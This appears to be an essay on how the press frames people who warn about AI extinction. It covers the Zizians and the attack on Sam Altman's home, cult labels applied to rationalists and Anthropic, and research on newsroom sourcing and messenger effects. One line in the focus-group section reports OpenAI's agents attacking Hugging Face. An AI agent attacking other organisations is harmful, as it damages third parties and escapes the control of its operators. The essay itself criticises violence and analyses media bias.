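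Investigators have linked the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists around a blogger called Ziz LaSota, to six deaths in three American states. The dead are a California landlord, a border agent shot during a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025, the parents of one member, and two people from the group itself. Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She denies federal gun charges that carry up to 15 years in prison (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*).

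Writers disagree about what AI had to do with the Zizians' violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, wrote that LaSota came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it, but added that she does not represent the rationalists. It is hard to see how the death of a landlord or a border agent could have slowed AI down. Brennan instead blames the Zizians' obscure version of decision theory, which required them always to escalate when threatened.

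That idea is connected to MIRI through decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, on which Yudkowsky and Soares have both published. They argue, roughly, that an agent should choose the general policy that would serve it best, given that others may predict its policy. If a blackmailer can predict who will pay, he will leave alone anybody who never pays, so never paying is the better policy, although paying might look cheaper once a threat has arrived. The Zizians' rule does not follow from this, because refusing to pay a blackmailer is different from attacking him. The policy also protects people only if the other side knows about it and would rather back down, and a police officer at a traffic stop does not know about it.

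LaSota had also turned against the community long before the killings of 2025. In 2019 police arrested her and three others after a masked protest at a retreat run by a rationalist training organisation. HuffPost Greece's *Συνελήφθη η ηγέτης της αίρεσης Zizians* reported in February 2025 that her writings showed strong hostility to groups that try to understand human thought through logic and science and include people worried about AI, which is a fair description of the rationalists.

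Brennan thinks that fear of AI made some people easier to exploit. Many rationalists expect extinction unless somebody makes a heroic effort, but few have the skills to work on the problem. The rest may attach themselves to any project that promises to help. They may also put up with gruelling sessions about their own psychology because they believe their procrastination is an obstacle to saving humanity. One person familiar with the Zizians described the appeal as "a story in which they matter". Fear of extinction can make people vulnerable in this way whether or not the danger is real.

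Two rationalist values added to the danger. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency" means pursuing a goal even when this breaks convention. Someone who has both and believes a bad theory will do more harm than someone who only believes the theory. Brennan credits the same habits with the community's early and correct views on masks during the Covid pandemic, and with its early warnings about AI.

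No one knows whether such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional", because a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than one without. Checking this would require counting the members and the troubled groups among rationalists and in another subculture of young people far from home.

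### Is the whole community a cult?

Lifton's marks of a cult fit some of the groups but not the community that produced them. Even Leverage had no worshipped leader, since those who knew it insisted that no single person was to blame. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has stayed out of running the community's houses and organisations, discourages people from isolating themselves, and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Members can leave and criticise him without being cut off socially.

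He also warned his readers about cults in two essays from 2007. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", he argued that any group with a purpose drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. In "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", he argued that when events contradict a group's beliefs, the doubters may leave first, making the average remaining member more fanatical than before. Publishing these essays suggests that he did not want a cult, but readers who have studied the warning signs may wrongly conclude that they are immune.

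Brennan criticizes Yudkowsky for implicitly promising, in his main series of essays, the Sequences, that anyone who learns the art of thinking better can join a small elite shaping humanity's future. This promise especially attracts people with serious problems, who join the community and find ordinary people who give barbecues. Some then look for somebody who will keep the promise.

The sociologist Colin Campbell's 1972 term "cultic milieu" describes the rationalist community better than "cult" does. It means the loose collection of people drawn to ideas that mainstream opinion rejects, from which small cults form and dissolve. A commenter on Max Read's newsletter recommended an earlier essay in which Brennan applied the term to rationalists, and explained that "cultic" here refers to "stigmatized knowledge", not to cults. Brennan thinks people become rationalists because they distrust authority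 and like to work things out for themselves, not because they are especially good at thinking. If so, the community would have taken up the fear of AI early whether or not the fear was justified.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Guards put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. Topky's *Útok na šéfa OpenAI*, citing court documents reported by the Associated Press, described a text police had found, which attacked the heads of AI companies and warned of humanity's approaching extinction.

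His fear of AI is therefore well documented, but his connection with campaigners is much thinner. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) acknowledged that he had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. The Associated Press story, published by Fortune as *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), reported the group's statement that none of the messages openly called for violence, though the group considered one "ambiguous". In December he wrote on the server that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

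Reporters revised their accounts of the suspect's connection to PauseAI as they learned more. In an early version of one article, The Decoder's headline, *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026), also called him a likely "Pause AI follower". After PauseAI objected, the new headline, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), mentioned only his fears of extinction.

By contrast, the Garry's List article *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* called the attack "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". Its evidence was that Moreno-Gama held six "community roles" within PauseAI and had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book four months earlier. A role on a chat server can be little more than a label on an account, so the six roles may mean very little. The recommendation does connect him with the book's argument, but many thousands of people have read the book and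 almost none of them have carried out such an attack, so it was not a predictable outcome.

Leading campaigners condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), both groups condemned the violence and said that the suspect had never been a member.

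Yudkowsky had a harder task, because he had asked governments in 2023 to be ready to bomb data centres. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published that April, opens with P. J. O'Rourke's joke that all taxes depend on a gun to somebody's head. It then distinguishes "two different shapes of violence", and its title rejects the unlawful one. In a comment, one reader summarised the practical point, that only worldwide control of the chips used to train AI would be enough, so anything that does not bring countries closer to an agreement does harm. An attack on one executive leaves every other laboratory running and makes governments less willing to listen.

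This is consistent with his 2023 proposal for a treaty enforced by states. Most people condemn violence by individuals while supporting violence by the state. Not all of his allies have been as careful. Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that a few people worried about AI were "at least flirting with the line" and needed to change how they talked.

Abrams's worry applies even to careful speakers. She argues that people who believe the end is near will tolerate more risk, and cites the Islamic State's use of apocalyptic ideas and a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. The poll weakens her case, since 40 per cent of American adults is about 100 million people and hardly any of them attack anybody. Most of the apocalyptic speakers she names are industry leaders, including Altman and Elon Musk, not rationalists. Hinton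 also warns that AI may kill everyone, so if a warning is irresponsible because an unstable person might act on it, his is too.

### From a strange community to a false claim

If the harshest account of the rationalists were accurate, critics could conclude modestly that the members' agreement with one another is worth little, or more boldly that the claim about AI is a faith and needs no answer.

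The modest conclusion, that agreement is weaker evidence when people took their view from one another, is sound. Brennan describes how someone can come to believe nonsense by meeting four people who already believe it and no critics. Suppose a reader gives the argument for AI risk a 1 per cent chance of being right, and a careful person is twice as likely to accept it if it is right as if it is wrong. Each independent acceptance then doubles the odds that the argument is right. If ten people accept it independently, the reader's estimate should rise to about 91 per cent. If nine of them simply followed the tenth, it should rise to only about 2 per cent.

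But the second answer is still no lower than 1 per cent. Groupthink can make a group's agreement worthless as evidence, but it can't turn that agreement into evidence against the claim. Critics may reply that every group that has expected the end of the world has been wrong so far. That is a reason to start with a low figure, but a weaker one than it sounds, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

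The discount also does not apply equally to all the rationalists' beliefs. Their argument has persuaded people well outside the Bay Area, including two Turing laureates, but far fewer accept the 99 per cent figure. Yudkowsky's theory of evaporative cooling may explain part of the gap, if more hopeful colleagues were more likely to leave MIRI. In closing, Brennan advises readers to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that nothing else matters. That advice is a reason to doubt near-certain predictions about a machine nobody has built.

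Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu came close to calling the AI safety community a religion when they described the book's stories of doom as unfalsifiable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they also complained that the community has no standard argument or unifying text, which fits poorly with the comparison, since religions usually have a scripture. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand for purely empirical evidence in the Sequences, but citing the founder's collected essays is a weak response to a charge of faith.

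A better test is whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes. MIT Technology Review's December 2025 feature on the doomers, which Obsolete reprinted in part, drew on interviews with 20 people who worry about AI. Most of them had slightly pushed back their estimates of when dangerous systems would arrive, over a year in which GPT-5 disappointed many users. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. Yudkowsky reversed his view of superintelligence in his early twenties, after founding an institute to build it.

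They did not become less sure that the danger was real, and Stuart Russell told the interviewer that the case "isn't about imminence". He is right to separate whether the danger is real from when it will arrive. A geologist can revise the date of an expected earthquake without doubting that the fault exists, but she can also show other people the fault. People who fear AI should tell the public what would lower their estimate. When a reporter asked Yudkowsky whether new research had changed his mind, he compared his forecast to rocks falling off cliffs, but that doesn't explain what would change it. That answer is the closest he comes to faith, and a reporter can criticize it without mentioning where anybody lives.

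### The laureates' connections

Ties to the community were not enough to attract the sect label, since Hinton and Bengio have ties too and did not attract it. Bengio's ties are the closer ones. In 2017, six years before he became known for his warnings, Open Philanthropy granted his institute, Mila, $2.4 million for AI safety research. His laboratory, LawZero, also shares donors with MIRI. Open Philanthropy has funded both, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave to LawZero, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported MIRI.

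These ties make Bengio's change of mind in 2023 a little less independent than it looks. He had accepted money from people who feared superintelligence and had read Russell's book in draft. But he remained unconvinced for years, until GPT-4 convinced him.

Hinton's ties to the community come from campaigns. He signed the statements of the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. In 2024 he also joined Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most expensive models for the ability to cause catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Opponents attacked it as the work of doomers, and the governor vetoed it.

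Metz's article about Hinton's resignation appeared before any of this happened. Later reporters usually named the organisation that had released a joint statement, as Roose did in 2023, but they treated it as the host of a list of signatures and not as a group Hinton belonged to. This is mostly reasonable, because signing a statement, as Steve Bannon did with one of them, does not make someone a member of the group that wrote it.

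When Bengio launched LawZero, the Financial Times reported that many of the donors funding it subscribed to effective altruism, and added the common criticism that the movement neglects present harms. At least one major newspaper, then, reported his connections plainly, without using language associated with sects.

MIT Technology Review's reporter, who counted the laureates among the doomers, used some of the language of membership. The feature described the doomers as a group with a bigger megaphone now that "some of its adherents win science's most prestigious awards", and "adherents" is a word people often use for followers of a religion. It introduced Hinton as "The Nobel laureate who's not sure what's coming", mentioning his prize and his doubt before any hint of membership. The reporter noted that most of these people would rather be known as advocates for AI safety than as literal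 doomsayers.

By then, "doomer" had become a very broad word. Fortune used it for Moreno-Gama in the headline of its story about the attack on Altman's home. When the same word covers a Nobel laureate and a man accused of attempted murder, readers can learn from it what the two men fear but not how they live.

### Anthropic

Unlike Yudkowsky, Anthropic has thousands of employees, many of them respected scientists, and a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. Reporters and some people in the industry have still described it as a cult. Palazzolo reported in *The Cult of Anthropic*, an article for The Information, that some researchers called the company's staff "cultish". In February 2026 Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion called Dario Amodei the "high priest and visionary" of the company's ideology. People close to Anthropic had described "a cult-like atmosphere" to her.

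Olson meant this partly as praise. She was explaining how a company of about 2,000 people had launched more than 30 products and features in a month while much larger rivals struggled. In her view, employees who share a mission waste less time on internal disputes. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told her that armies fight better when they believe in their cause. But she questioned whether the culture could survive the pressure to grow.

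In November, Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post published a longer investigation based on conversations with more than ten current and former employees. Znews, a Vietnamese news site, retold much of it. Even candidates for administrative jobs at Anthropic must pass a culture interview, and one had to read Amodei's essays beforehand. One source said a recruiter told a rejected candidate that the interview had tested whether they were ready to join the "cult", though earlier in its article Znews attributes the comparison to a candidate. Anthropic also investigated a leak of Amodei's views on Middle Eastern money and dismissed the employee it held responsible.

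Some of this is ordinary, since many companies screen applicants for enthusiasm and sack people who leak. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reported that the culture interview includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, which might equally be a sensible way to keep out people who only want to get rich. The founders' living arrangements are less usual. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal profile, Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, shared a house in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. More than half of the founding team lived there over the years. Daniela later married Karnofsky. Both siblings now decline to call themselves effective altruists.

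Anthropic fits Lifton's criteria for a cult poorly. It pays its staff extremely well, and The Week's *Anthropic* quoted a New York Times writer's observation that nearly all of its 5,300 employees had become millionaires. Coxon left and denounced the company on television. Anthropic fits Greenberg's looser criteria much better, because it has unusual beliefs and its leader regularly gives the staff talks that employees call "Dario Vision Quests".

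Reporters have described these meetings very differently, depending on what each reporter set out to explain. Palazzolo found "more than slight religious overtones" in them. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, presented them as a management technique that let Amodei avoid "corpo speak". According to Znews, the name is a joke among the staff.

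Anthropic's wealth and scientists did not protect it from the label, and its effective altruist ties may have helped to attract it. Omni's *Amodeis ”sekt*, a Swedish explainer prompted by the Post's investigation, went straight from the company's "almost sect-like" culture to the question of how "odd doomsday prophets" had gained influence over AI companies. But the Post's evidence was about hiring, secrecy and devotion to a leader, which would have been newsworthy at a company without effective altruist ties.

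Ilya Sutskever's case points the same way. He was Hinton's student and a co-founder of OpenAI, and few researchers have stronger scientific records. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that he had led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with bad goals. Employees told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. His own conduct drew this religious language, though he did not belong to a Berkeley group house. Hinton and Bengio have never given reporters similar behavior to describe.

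## How newsrooms choose experts and what audiences make of them

Reporters usually choose their sources and wording in a hurry, so some ordinary newsroom habits would have favoured Hinton and Bengio over Yudkowsky even if no reporter had an opinion about any of them. Researchers have measured several of these habits, mostly by counting whom newspapers quote.

### Calling the same people again

Before ChatGPT, news coverage of AI academics focused on a handful of them. For a 2019 Reuters Institute report, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Scott Brennen and three colleagues searched 114 large news outlets from 1980 onwards for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned academics on each list received 76.9 per cent of the mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States. More than half of the academics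 on each list were never mentioned.

Scholars' standing among scientists did not explain who got the attention. The ten scholars whom other researchers cited most received only 7.5 per cent of the mentions in Britain and 3.6 per cent in the United States. Ties to industry predicted mentions best. In Britain, scholars with such ties received roughly 35 times as many mentions as other scholars, and in the United States roughly 21 times as many, though these estimates are very uncertain. Two of the 12 most mentioned people were philosophers.

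Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, wrongly summarised the 2019 study as showing that the ten most cited scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. This mistake makes newspapers look as if they had simply followed the scientists' own ranking. The paper also gave women's share of the experts as 6 per cent, which was their share of the names on the two lists (18 out of 300). Those women received 6.7 per cent of the mentions overall, with 11.4 per cent in the American press (eight women) and 1.4 per cent in the British press (ten women).

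The 2019 figures cover an earlier period and exclude Hinton and Bengio, who worked in Canada, and Yudkowsky, who lacked the academic email address the researchers required. But the researchers' interviews with British technology journalists help explain why the same few names recur. A reporter on a deadline has good reason to call someone who has already given a usable quotation. One journalist said that broadcasters who find a person with "a plausible manner" stick to them "for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter admitted to rewriting material that other people had gathered, and called this "bridging the line with stealing".

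Many reporters covered Hinton's resignation by reusing quotations from earlier articles. Reporters who reuse a quotation tend to reuse the description that came with it, whether that is "godfather" or "prophet of doom". This resembles Merton's Matthew effect, in which recognition brings more recognition, except that newspapers can spread a bad reputation as easily as a good one. A small difference between two early articles can become a large one across hundreds, even though most of the later writers add nothing of their own.

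A few reporters also write much of the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,098 articles that four British and American outlets published over 11 years. Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of them, about one in 15. He broke the story of Hinton's resignation and later portrayed Lighthaven as a temple, so his choices probably had more influence than one reporter's usually do.

### A few words of introduction

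News reports introduce most sources in a few words. Readers understand "Nobel laureate" and "former Google scientist" without further explanation, but few have heard of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so "president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" tells them little. A reporter who tries to explain the institute will soon have to explain Yudkowsky, LessWrong and the Bay Area too. Coxon and Hubinger were easier to introduce because Anthropic was already famous.

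Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the New York Times used the word "expert" between January and March 2024. Of the people quoted in its articles on AI, 67 per cent worked for commercial technology companies. Its reporters called company staff "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and they tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics whatever they were arguing. Barakat works for a public-interest firm that studies the politics of technology. The percentage is firmer evidence than the examples, which somebody with different sympathies might have chosen differently.

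German newspapers leaned less towards industry. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues coded 1,247 speakers in articles on text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Business and science each supplied about 30 per cent of the speakers. Elon Musk and Sam Altman each accounted for less than 3 per cent, a far lower concentration than in the 2019 study. The difference does not show a trend, because the German study counted everyone a newspaper quoted and the 2019 study counted mentions of people on a fixed list.

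The German team also classified the speakers by expertise, using categories it adapted from Collins and Evans. Of the 730 speakers with some relevant expertise, about 41 per cent knew how to develop AI, 25 per cent offered moral judgements (among them the novelist John Grisham) and 20 per cent studied how the technology works or what it does. The coverage therefore included about twice as many developers as people who could independently assess their work.

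One of the team's coding rules repeats the newsroom habit the team was measuring. Coders could classify an employee of an AI company as an expert in developing AI from the job alone, but they had to read the statements of anyone without such a clear position. Under this rule, Altman's job qualifies him as an expert, while a coder would have to read Yudkowsky's statements before classifying him.

### Bender's complaint

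In Prospect, Emily Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed" in the autumn 2026 reports on Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton. According to the magazine's essay, interviewers believe people from the industry uncritically and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants journalists to consult "many different kinds of expertise".

Bender took the argument further that November in an interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). She argued that doomers and enthusiasts both present all-powerful machines as inevitable. Journalists, in her view, then offer the public a choice between good supermachines and bad ones, and nobody looks for a position in between.

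Bender is right that building a model does not make somebody an authority on its consequences, as Hinton's advice about radiologists showed. But her picture of doomers as people who think superintelligence is inevitable does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, whose call for a ban would make little sense if they believed that. If newsrooms followed her remedy and stopped treating work on AI models as the main qualification, they would call linguists more often, but they might also call Yudkowsky more often, since he has spent more than twenty years thinking about how a superintelligence would behave.

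Some journalists did question the insiders that autumn. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described employees of OpenAI and Anthropic comparing their estimates of extinction as "a very, very strange niche community". The writer also agreed with Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, that most of these people know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. This is a more useful form of Bender's objection, because a reporter can act on it, for example by asking a virologist about a predicted pandemic. The writer did not dismiss the warnings, and criticised left-leaning readers who did so by reflex. The phrase "niche community" resembles the language in features on the rationalists, although the writer was describing staff at two of the world's most valuable companies.

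### The news desk and the feature desk

Newsrooms also need an event to report, such as a famous scientist's resignation or a statement with several hundred signatures. Yudkowsky's warning that AI might kill everyone was not news on an ordinary day, because he had been making it for two decades.

Hinton resigned when newsrooms were looking for people like him. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, coverage rose tenfold on the six months before, and reporters wrote more about experts and political leaders and connected AI more closely with danger. In the German newspapers, ordinary chatbot users were the most common speakers at first, but developers and people offering moral judgements overtook them in April 2023, just after the pause letter. The German team suggests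 the letter caused the change, which is plausible but hard to prove from the timing alone.

An announcement usually goes to a news reporter, who has a few hours to establish who said what, why the person matters and who disagrees. Such reporting favours people with titles. A feature writer may have months, and needs scenes and characters. Communal houses, a solstice festival and a conference centre with a building called Eigenspace are good material, and a feature about a community will describe how its members live whether or not the writer thinks they are right. Coxon's circle of London rationalists, for example, appeared in a profile.

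An invented example shows how much the mix of features and news reports alone could matter. Suppose that religious vocabulary appears in 60 per cent of features and 10 per cent of news reports, whoever they are about. If 70 of every 100 articles about the rationalists are features, 45 of the 100 will contain such vocabulary (42 features and 3 news reports). If only 20 of every 100 articles about the laureates are features, the total is 20 (12 features and 8 news reports). Articles about the rationalists are then more than twice as likely to contain religious vocabulary, even though writers treat both groups the same way.

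In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, former Axios journalist Ryan Heath says that "news is inherently negative" and that he was not surprised when the darker scenario got more clicks. The appeal of alarming news explains why both groups received attention, but not why they received different kinds of attention.

### How often newspapers mention extinction

Extinction did not dominate news about AI before late 2024, although coverage of Hinton and Yudkowsky might suggest that it did. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to list the harms described in 42,853 English-language articles, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these harms into six categories. Harms to society ranked first and existential risks fifth, ahead only of environmental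 harms. Bender's complaint that journalists discuss only whether supermachines will be good or bad is therefore too sweeping for those years. However, the count does not distinguish front-page stories from brief mentions, and it ends nearly two years before Coxon resigned.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found something closer to what she describes. Between 2020 and 2023, coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo generally treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. Hinton's warnings fit that story well, since he thinks superhuman AI is probably coming and could turn out well or badly, but a demand that nobody build it does not fit.

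The choice of speaker also affects the tone of coverage. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, all from the year before the boom in generative AI. The coverage was generally cautious, but it was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. Reporters who were used to developers praising their products had reason to notice a developer who was afraid of his own.

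When a debate has two sides, audiences may also try to place each speaker on one of them. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified whether to slow or speed up AI development as one of the main debates, and noted that a nuanced position is hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame. Hinton's position is that AI will probably not destroy us but that the risk is far too high. That nuance may be why headline writers kept shortening his view.

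### Whether the messenger matters

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some people read a warning from Hinton or Bengio and others read the same warning from Yudkowsky, or a poll on how much the public trusts each of them. The available studies address these questions only indirectly.

The nearest thing to a comparison is *AI X-risk in the News*, a small survey from April 2023 by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the danger better known. It showed each of seven groups of 50 Americans one media item and measured how many people became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction. Yudkowsky's TIME article raised awareness in 48 per cent of those who were shown it. A Fox News article on Hinton, the "godfather" who had told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, did so in about 30 per cent.

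This is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is more persuasive than Hinton. With 50 readers per article, the percentages represent about 24 and 15 people, and a gap that wide would appear by chance roughly one time in 15 if the articles were equally persuasive. The articles also came from different outlets, and Hinton's remark was much milder than Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die. But the result counts against the idea that ordinary readers needed a famous scientist before taking extinction seriously.

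*Paper summary* describes an earlier study by the same organisation, which tested ten items on 500 Americans and Dutch people. The share whose awareness rose ranged from 26 to 64 per cent. One reader pointed out that reputation could not explain which items did well, because an article mostly about Stephen Hawking had an ordinary effect, while a CNN clip that was mainly an interview with a documentary filmmaker did better. The filmmaker spoke very fluently, a quality the British journalist thought broadcasters looked for.

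Experiments on related subjects suggest that the messenger matters less than expected. Researchers told people that AI was either good or bad for the environment, and it made little difference to people's beliefs whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. But journalists are also respectable messengers, so the result may not apply to someone the press has called a prophet.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in the summer of 2026. The first script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the new script was much more persuasive. The researchers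 also made other changes, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the messenger. The first script also relied on company heads, whom people have reasons to distrust that do not apply to a retired professor.

Americans seem to prefer that scientists, rather than companies, decide how advanced AI develops. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), they put international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies for that role. The institute campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, and its question was about who should decide, not whom people believe about extinction. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that opinion on AI was not polarised by party, but that trust in scientists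 to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. A Nobel Prize may therefore reassure some readers more than others.

Campaigners can also overestimate the effect of well-known experts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that, although the Center for AI Safety's statement received a lot of attention, there is little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures increased public interest. Awareness has grown since, and in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory guesses that growth sped up because of advances in AI and the incidents of the summer of 2026. That would fit what the focus groups said.

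### A fair comparison

Metz's articles on Hinton and the rationalists shared a reporter and a newspaper, but differed in year, subject and type of story. A researcher who wanted to isolate the effect of the messenger would have to keep all of these the same. The outlet matters because, as Allaham and colleagues found, newspapers of different political leanings emphasise different AI risks. The claim matters most. Hinton's 10 per cent and Yudkowsky's 99 per cent would be a poor comparison, but both men say that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone and that companies should not build one now. Yudkowsky and Soares said so in their book in the autumn of 2025, and Hinton and Bengio signed the call for a ban a few weeks later. A good place to start would be to compare how the same newspapers reported the two events.

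Coders would then record how each report introduces the speaker, whether anybody challenges the claim and on what grounds, and whether the writer uses religious words. Here is an invented pair:

- "Ruth Hale, who won the Turing Award, warned on Tuesday that AI could kill everyone. Other scientists called the danger remote."
- "Martin Frost, the guru of a Berkeley movement, prophesied on Tuesday that AI could kill everyone. Other scientists called the danger remote."

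| | Hale | Frost |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Turing Award | None |
| Community | None | "Berkeley movement" |
| Challenge to the claim | One sentence, on the evidence | One sentence, on the evidence |
| Religious vocabulary | None | "Guru", "prophesied" |

Both reports challenge the claim equally, so the difference is in the introductions and the verbs. Replacing "guru" with "founder" and "prophesied" with "warned" would remove the slant without changing any facts.

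Two people should code each article separately, and whoever judges the challenge should work from a copy with the names and titles blacked out. These judgements are harder to agree on than they look. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. The German team reached only 0.64 on one of its questions, below the 0.8 that researchers normally want.

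If editors send feature writers to the rationalists and news reporters to the laureates, that decision is part of how newsrooms treat them, and matching by type of story would hide it. The researcher should therefore publish the overall difference as well as the matched one. In the invented example about features, the overall difference was 25 points and the matched difference was zero, and both figures were correct. It would also help to include people who warn about AI but have only some of the relevant traits, such as Russell, a professor without a Nobel or Turing prize, and Hubinger, who used to work at MIRI and now works at Anthropic.

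Counting words in newspapers does not show what readers make of the coverage. That requires an experiment. A pollster who has run several surveys on AI risk has said that testing different messengers would be relatively straightforward. Such a test would need more people than the 2023 survey had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 48 against 30 per cent, a researcher would need about 115 readers for each version of an article. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,500 per version. The most informative design would use four versions of one article, describing the same speaker as a Nobel laureate, a resident of a Berkeley group house, both or neither. Readers' answers would show how much the prize adds to the speaker's credibility, how much the group house takes away, and whether readers would still see a laureate who lived in one as a scientist.
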